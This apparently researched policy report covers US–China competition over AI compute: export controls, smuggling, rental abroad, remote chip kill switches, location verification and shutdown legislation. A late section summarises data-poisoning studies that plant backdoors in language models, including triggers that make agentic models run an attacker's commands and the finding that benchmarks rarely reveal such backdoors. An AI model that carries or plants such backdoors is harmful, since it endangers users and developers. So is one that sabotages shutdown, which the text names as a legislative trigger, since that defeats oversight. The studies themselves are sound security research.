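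American officials were slow to treat chip smuggling as serious. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, said that it "probably gets more airtime than it should" (Combs, 2025, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*). He pointed out that AI servers come in racks weighing tonnes. But Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is comparable to everything xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

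### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips abroad without breaking American law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. It suggests that Chinese companies preferred third countries to the United States because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on American soil. *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, gives the example of Tencent, which obtained 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider in contracts worth $1.2 billion.

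Estimates of how much US compute China rents through the cloud are even less certain than those for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available, and there is no evidence that Chinese firms rent close to that much. Cloud companies do not publish the number, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know it unless it requires providers to identify their customers.

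Companies that rent chips depend on the owner, who can withdraw access. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, so most of the effect will come in 2027. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, might release its next flagship model in early 2027 or later instead of by the end of 2026.

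Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in under a month, The Business Times reported. If the new rule caused that fall, it made compute cheaper for China's competitors as well as scarcer for China.

Later in November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary. Alibaba denied Apex had ever diverted controlled chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Chris McGuire, a former American export-control official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed because it left out a provision on foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, at least about the most advanced chips, since these are already covered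 by the worldwide rule on AI chips.

### Efficient training, distillation and the Moonshot accusation

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek's small training run for V3 was an early example. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that, by the company's own assessment, performs as well as models three or four times larger. Many developers have made similar gains, and export controls cannot stop them from using better training methods.

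Distillation is a different way to save compute. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, so it repeats less of the trial and error that produced those answers. The practice is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way.

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced five days earlier. He wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely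 unfounded".

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips. Chiacu and colleagues' article, from Reuters, reported that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. The AFP account in the Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, describes the servers Moonshot acquired and the ones it accessed in Thailand as separate. The difference matters because someone would have had to break the controls for Moonshot to acquire such servers, but at the time it could generally rent them legally in Thailand.

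The accusation rests on information that the American government says it holds. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time passed between the two launches. Moonshot could still have learned from earlier models. Anthropic had previously accused it of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation seems to have mattered to other Chinese developers too, since The Business Times reports that better safeguards against it contributed to Z.AI's delay.

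### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so the table adds estimates for both.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Approximate share of world total |
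|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | About 1.2 million | Just over 5% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3% (1% to 7%) |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | 3% to over 40% |

If smuggling is at its median estimate and rental at its low estimate, China can use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 11% to 12% of the world total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of roughly 15% for China and 70% for the United States. China can therefore probably use about twice the compute counted in the ownership figures, but still far less than the United States can.

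American and Chinese models are much closer in performance than the two countries' hardware. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*, which takes the figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2026. This gap is a poor measure of how many people each country can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run, both of which depend heavily on compute. But it is evidence against the claim that the controls have kept Chinese developers from reaching capabilities that American developers already have.

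### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to the state of Chinese chipmaking. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, concludes that export controls constrain every stage of that supply chain and that China is many years from making globally competitive AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, even if Huawei and the Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

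Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a market it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. The research firm DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That would give them about 13% of the world market, though low yields and scarce memory limit their output.

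Through 2026, the controls have probably deprived China of much more compute than Chinese-made chips have replaced. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other restricted countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. As a rough estimate, if China would otherwise have bought 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei's production, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, would replace less than a fifth of the loss. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the domestic market, so all Chinese makers together might replace up to two fifths. Chinese demand might not have kept pace with Nvidia's growth, in which case the loss would be smaller.

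The critics have a better case about the future. Each chip Huawei sells pays for its next design and gives engineers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek has been doing. A later American cut-off would therefore do less damage. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a priority for many years before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when Nvidia's were better.

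### Reach, duration and response

The controls affect every AI developer in China, which an attack on a few buildings could not do. But they only slow each developer's growth and don't remove the chips it already has. No leading Chinese developer is known to have stopped work because of them. The clearest effects are delays of a few months to a year in releasing models, and fewer chips for serving customers.

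A licence requirement lasts as long as the government keeps it, so its duration doesn't depend on how long repairs take. In practice, the controls have had gaps, and the government has withdrawn one of them. The H800 was on sale for about seven months before the rules covered it, overseas rental of chips stayed open for four years, and the American government dropped its restriction on the H20 after three months. Nvidia had lobbied to keep selling in China, and a state that withholds supplies has to keep resisting such pressure from its own companies.

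China has responded by withholding supplies of its own. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, the day after the US government announced the new controls on memory. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earth elements, some of them essential for powerful magnets. The next month, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. The shortage of this cheap component disrupted American production within weeks, whereas chip controls had taken years to slow China's AI developers.

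The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States allows. In 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, and later told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Chinese developers want these chips, so the government has evidently decided that some shortage now is better than depending on a supplier that could cut it off later.

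China has also begun to guard its own AI technology. In January 2026, its commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese export-control law.

These countermeasures have won concessions. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. In October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so the United States temporarily gave up part of its restrictions to keep the minerals coming.

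After the November 2026 rental rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of violating understandings between the two countries, VOA reported. China's commerce ministry indicated that the country could retaliate again, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

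## Remote disabling of chips and chipmaking machines

Export controls leave a rival with the chips and machines it already has. A remote switch could disable that equipment without anyone crossing a border or damaging a building, so it would come closest to a literal kill switch. The idea drew public attention through a switch that reportedly exists on chipmaking machines in Taiwan and another that the Chinese government suspected in an American chip. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such a switch on either kind of equipment, so estimates of its effects depend on how it would work.

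### ASML's machines at TSMC

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan (Bloomberg Law, *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, 2024). American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When the Dutch government asked ASML about it, the company assured officials that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML and TSMC did not comment on the report, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* (2024), so neither has confirmed how the switch works or whether ASML could turn the machines back on.

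The switch would keep an invader from using captured machines. Like any other halt at TSMC, a shutdown would stop only the production of new chips and would probably set American developers back more than Chinese ones. That might be acceptable in a war in which the United States and its allies had already lost the factories, but using the switch in peacetime to slow Chinese AI would make little sense.

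An invader might produce little in the factories even without a switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts and software. If he was right, the switch would mainly stop production sooner.

The older ASML machines in China also need maintenance, which the United States has considered restricting. The original version of the Match Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing some machines already in China. Lawmakers have since softened the bill to require American permission instead, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Refusing permission would take effect more slowly than a remote switch, as parts wore out, but it would affect machines that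 Chinese chipmakers actually use.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could use a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security, to track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The American government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

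TRT World (2025) reported the regulator's claim that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. The regulator also said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents, though Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

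Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer denial in English and Chinese the following week. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The company also argued that such controls would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Anyone who gained control of a kill switch could use it, and Nvidia pointed out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use its GPUs. This argument is weaker against proposals that cover only data-centre chips, but a hacker who could disable those could still do enormous damage.

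Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained a remote shutdown function. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the allegation, and the Chinese government had a reason to make it, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

Chinese regulators went on to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, and by August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American export controls and the growth of Huawei explain at least part of this decline, so it is hard to say how many sales Nvidia lost to fear of a hidden switch.

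### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that worried the Chinese regulator came partly from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he was planning a bill that would direct American regulators to require two functions, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. One would verify that a chip was where its export licence allowed it to be, and the other would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up.

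Only the first of these is in the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A draft of the bill prohibited any feature that could disable a chip's functions without due process and left more invasive controls, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The Act would therefore help the American government find smuggled chips but would not let it turn them off.

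The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism need not be part of the chip, and Commerce could choose regular inspections of data centres or a system in which chips exchange signals with servers at known locations. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), would also have accepted regular certifications from American companies that kept control of their chips abroad.

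The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

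Nvidia's next step makes his account more believable. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Judging by Epoch AI's count of chips sold, those GPUs are probably a few per cent of the world's AI chips at most.

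Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down for 11 days in November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. Eastland reported that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The bill was not yet law, but Congress had passed one every year for half a century.

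### How location verification works

The signalling method relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

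Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur contacts a chip that is meant to be in the same city. The nearest parts of southern China are almost 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take about 19 milliseconds even over a straight cable. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in China. It might still be in Singapore or southern Thailand, but another server could narrow down its location.

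A slow reply is harder to interpret. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be up to 3,000 km away, or it could be in the right building on a busy network. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that someone has moved it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests using the method as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if the result looks wrong. It also notes that the method provides little information about chips that are still in transit or in a warehouse.

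Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signalling was the cheapest of the options in the bill.

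### What a renewable licence would add

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, Newsroom America reports. If licences also expired, the issuer could disable a chip by not renewing its licence.

In such a design, the chip would hold a digital permit, signed by the issuer, with an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and the date, and would stop working or slow down once the permit expired. The issuer could make renewal depend on a successful location check. To turn a chip off, the issuer would only have to withhold the next permit, which would work even if it could no longer send the chip a command.

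The length of the permits would determine how quickly the issuer could disable the chips. If permits lasted 30 days and expired evenly through the month, an issuer that stopped renewing them would disable half of the chips within 15 days and all of them within 30. Daily permits would work much faster, but a one-day failure at the issuer could then stop every customer's chips, including those of American companies and allies. Longer permits would protect customers from short failures but give a rival more warning.

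The chips would stay off until the issuer renewed their permits or the owner replaced the hardware. Unlike a bombing, this would leave the chips intact, and the issuer could restore service as part of a deal. A government might find it easier to negotiate over disabled chips than over destroyed ones. That might also make it more willing to disable them, even though the rival would still lose computing power while they were off.

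### How much of a rival's compute a switch could cover

If manufacturers build a remote off switch into new chips, it won't affect chips made earlier. How quickly the switch spreads through a rival's stock depends on how fast the rival adds new chips and whether they come from manufacturers that install it.

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, somewhat slower than the world's stock grew in 2025, and every new chip can be disabled remotely. If the country starts with 100 units of compute that can't be disabled remotely, it has 250 units after a year, of which the 150 new ones, or 60%, can be. After two years it has 625 units, of which 525, or 84%, can be disabled remotely. Accounting for the retirement of old chips would raise these shares a little.

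Coverage is much lower if the rival changes its suppliers. The table keeps the same growth rate and varies only what the rival buys.

| What the rival buys | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips with the switch | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Half with the switch, half without | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| Only chips with the switch for one year, then none | 60% | 24% | 10% |
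| No chips with the switch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is probably too favourable to the rival, because a country that stopped buying foreign chips might not be able to keep growing its stock so fast. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold in the second year, the switch would still cover 40% of it. The rival would have reduced its risk by accepting slower growth, roughly as China has done with the H20.

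China is already close to the bottom row for chips that its companies buy legally for data centres. A switch on future American chips would affect China mainly through smuggled chips and those its companies rent abroad. The owner of a rented chip can already cut off the customer, so a switch would make the most difference for smuggled ones. Smuggled chips provided about a quarter of the compute available to China at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling and the low estimate of rentals are right. But chips already in China would not have the switch, and its coverage would grow only if smuggling continued.

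### Whether to disclose the switch

A manufacturer that discloses a remote off switch gives foreign buyers a reason to choose another supplier. The Information Technology Industry Council, an industry lobby, makes a version of this argument in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It says American allies increasingly worry about the security and reliability of American technology. It considers those worries unfounded but says the Act would make them worse. The lobby has an interest in avoiding regulation, but buyers do have good reason to be wary of a supplier whose government could shut down their data centres.

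If the manufacturer hides the switch, it can keep selling until someone finds the switch. After that, customers everywhere would have to wonder what else the manufacturer had hidden. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that a proven backdoor would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's global business. Using a hidden switch would also reveal it, so a government could probably surprise a rival with it only once. A hidden switch also couldn't deter a rival, because the rival wouldn't know about it.

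The H20 episode suggests that suspicion alone can do some of this damage. Nvidia had to defend itself against an unproven accusation, which American proposals for tracking chips had made more plausible. The Chinese government may have exaggerated its fears, but customers cannot easily check that a complex chip contains nothing hidden.

Buyers may stay with a supplier even after a remote switch is disclosed. Chipmakers kept ordering ASML's machines after Bloomberg's report, since nobody else sells an equivalent. TSMC also has little reason to object to a switch meant for use against an invader. A Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips has more reason to change suppliers, because the switch would be aimed at it and Huawei offers an alternative, though a worse one. A disclosed switch is therefore most practical where buyers have no other supplier or agree with its purpose, and the leading rival in AI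 is unlikely to meet either condition for long.

### Verification without a switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can avoid much of this dilemma by asking only for verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It adds that location checks would need little technical change because chips already transmit temperature and power-use data. Trade associations first want proof that the technology works on a global scale. The Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof.

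Location checks could help enforce export controls without disabling anything. If chips sold to a Malaysian data centre stopped passing their checks, American officials could inspect the site, prosecute the seller or refuse further sales. They would also learn of a diversion much sooner. For example, regular checks would have shown whether the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not account for were still where they should be.

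The same checks could support a treaty. If two countries agreed to limit their AI development, each could declare its large data centres and let the other verify that the chips stayed there. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" would need monitoring of this kind. Chinese manufacturers would have to include the function as well, and both sides would have to trust the servers and the signatures. A chip's location also doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. According to Dataquest, a later version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". These could help with that problem, but they would give foreign customers more reason to worry about their privacy.

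Mistakes do less harm under location verification than under licensing, because a chip that wrongly fails a location check is inspected rather than disabled.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require American developers to be able to shut down their own AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover systems developed using more than $100 million of compute, if the company operating them earned at least $500 million a year from the technology.

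These companies would have to keep the ability to block users, reduce a system's compute, disable particular capabilities or shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or unintended AI behaviour causing at least 10 deaths. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers.

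The Act relies on an operator that cooperates and is subject to American law. Homeland Security could order an American company to suspend its model, but it could not make DeepSeek suspend its model in Hangzhou. An American developer that had released its weights could shut down its own service, but copies that others had downloaded would keep working. The Act would also require the developer to preserve the weights after a shutdown so it could restart the model after the emergency.

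## Faults that spread through shared software and data: the CrowdStrike outage and a poisoning experiment

A remote off switch works only on equipment whose maker has installed one, but a common-mode failure spreads through software or data that many organisations already share. The accidental CrowdStrike outage in 2024 and a poisoning experiment published in 2025 give some idea of how far such a fault could spread, although neither was an attack on an AI developer.

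### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update contained 21 input fields but Falcon was built to handle 20, and the mismatch crashed the Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, as estimated in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

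The disruption was widespread despite that small percentage, because many of CrowdStrike's customers are large organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights and businesses closed. The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024) cites an estimate by Parametrix, an insurance company, that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but technicians still had to repair the ones that had crashed. CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by counting its sensors, the copies of Falcon running on customers' machines.

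| Date in July 2024 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 19 | CrowdStrike withdraws the update; technicians start repairing machines by hand and restore many within hours |
| 20 | Microsoft reports that hundreds of its engineers are helping customers |
| 22 | CrowdStrike introduces automated repairs |
| 24 | More than 97% of sensors are online again |
| 29 | About 99% are online, which is within the normal weekly variation |

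Some services took longer to recover than the machines they ran on. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system had fallen far behind. Even so, most of the disruption ended within days.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update and helped with repairs. An attacker would have done neither, so a deliberate fault can do more damage than an accidental one. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. A deliberate fault can also spread back to the attacker's country, as NotPetya did when it reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

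CrowdStrike has since made a repeat less likely. Before the outage, customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not the kind of rapid update that failed. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

### What software do AI developers share?

The CrowdStrike fault did not affect Linux, the operating system on nearly all the machines that train large AI models. A fault in Linux itself could reach almost every developer, including those in the attacker's own country. A fault in Nvidia's software could reach many of them but would not affect Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic could keep working on its Google and Amazon chips, and DeepSeek could use whatever Ascend chips it had.

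Developers also install updates at different times. They usually avoid changing the software on a cluster during a long training run, because even an ordinary bug could ruin weeks of work. A faulty update would probably stop some developers first and give the others time to avoid it.

### The 2025 poisoning experiment

AI developers share data as well as software. Many train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means placing documents in a model's training data to make the model behave badly. It can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

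Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest test of this at the time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more data. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in all.

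Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in models of any size, but with 250 it worked in all of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Most researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models.

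This result is worrying for security, but it is little evidence about whether poisoning would slow a rival's AI development. The poisoned models worked normally unless the trigger phrase appeared in their input. A developer with such a model would have a flaw to fix, but the model would still be about as capable as the developer had intended.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, which companies put a model through before releasing it. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The model that the Huawei-led team post-trained has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest one in the experiment.

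Attackers must also get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because developers can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

The first three studies in the table test whether the effects of poisoning survive later training or how those effects vary with model size. The fourth measures how much poisoning weakens a model in general.

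| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained to run commands on a computer | The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models |
| Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned to favour one company over another | Larger models kept less of the bias after post-training |
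| *PoisonForge* (2026) | Poisoning in a later stage of training, on models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters | No consistent link between size and vulnerability |
| Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* | General loss of quality as the poisoned share of the data grows | The loss rose with the share, roughly as a power law |

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning could make a model run an attacker's command, a more harmful behaviour than producing gibberish. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test requests, and the largest did so on 93%. With the other kind, the largest model did so on about 10%.

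That 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers used 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not seem to apply to more complicated behaviour.

Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of model size. After post-training, their smallest models kept about 40% of the bias and the largest kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different behaviours with different post-training, so both results could be right. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting the training data, as some developers do, removed gibberish-type poison but left about two thirds of the planted false claims.

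None of these studies trained a poisoned model from scratch at close to the size of the leading models. It is still unknown whether size makes a frontier model more or less vulnerable.

### Poisoning that makes the whole model worse

A state trying to slow its rival would want to weaken the whole model, which is what Halder and colleagues studied. They measured a model's perplexity, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary text, and fitted the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, to the formula

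Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

In simple theories of training, a would be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and the error near those values grows with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the data may explain the difference.

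Whatever the exact exponent, the damage depends on the poisoned share, so as the rival's dataset grows, an attacker needs more documents to do the same damage. The 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were a share about 6,000 times smaller than 1%, so if a were 1, they would do about 6,000 times less general damage than a 1% share. This applies the formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it, but it suggests why a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor without making the model noticeably worse.

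### Why training runs survive faults

Large training runs break down so often that developers plan for it. Meta reported in 2024 that the run for its Llama 3 405B model, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption.

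Later systems do better. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 chips had spent 97% of its time on useful training.

Automatic restarts from checkpoints account for much of this. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop wastes half an hour of work on average, plus the time to find the fault and restart. Crashing the run once would cause the kind of delay that Meta's engineers dealt with several times a day. To do serious harm, an attacker would have to keep crashing the run, or destroy the checkpoints and all their backups.

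Checkpoints are less useful against a fault that damages a model slowly, because every checkpoint saved after the fault began contains some of the damage. If the poisoned documents are scattered through the whole dataset, there may be no clean checkpoint to go back to. The developer would then have to remove the documents and either train the model further on clean data or retrain it from scratch.

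Developers can often notice slow damage, though. They watch the model's prediction error throughout the run and return to an earlier checkpoint if it jumps. They also train smaller models first to predict how well the large one should do at each stage. These checks can even reveal chips that silently produce wrong numbers, and Meta attributed six of its interruptions to such errors. Before release, developers test the finished model on mathematics, programming and other tasks, which would show if it was much weaker than expected.

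These tests are poor at finding backdoors. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In *PoisonForge*, poisoned models also scored within one percentage point of the originals. A backdoor that leaves the model's abilities intact is therefore easier to hide than damage that would end the rival's lead.

### Is covert degradation the cheapest sabotage?

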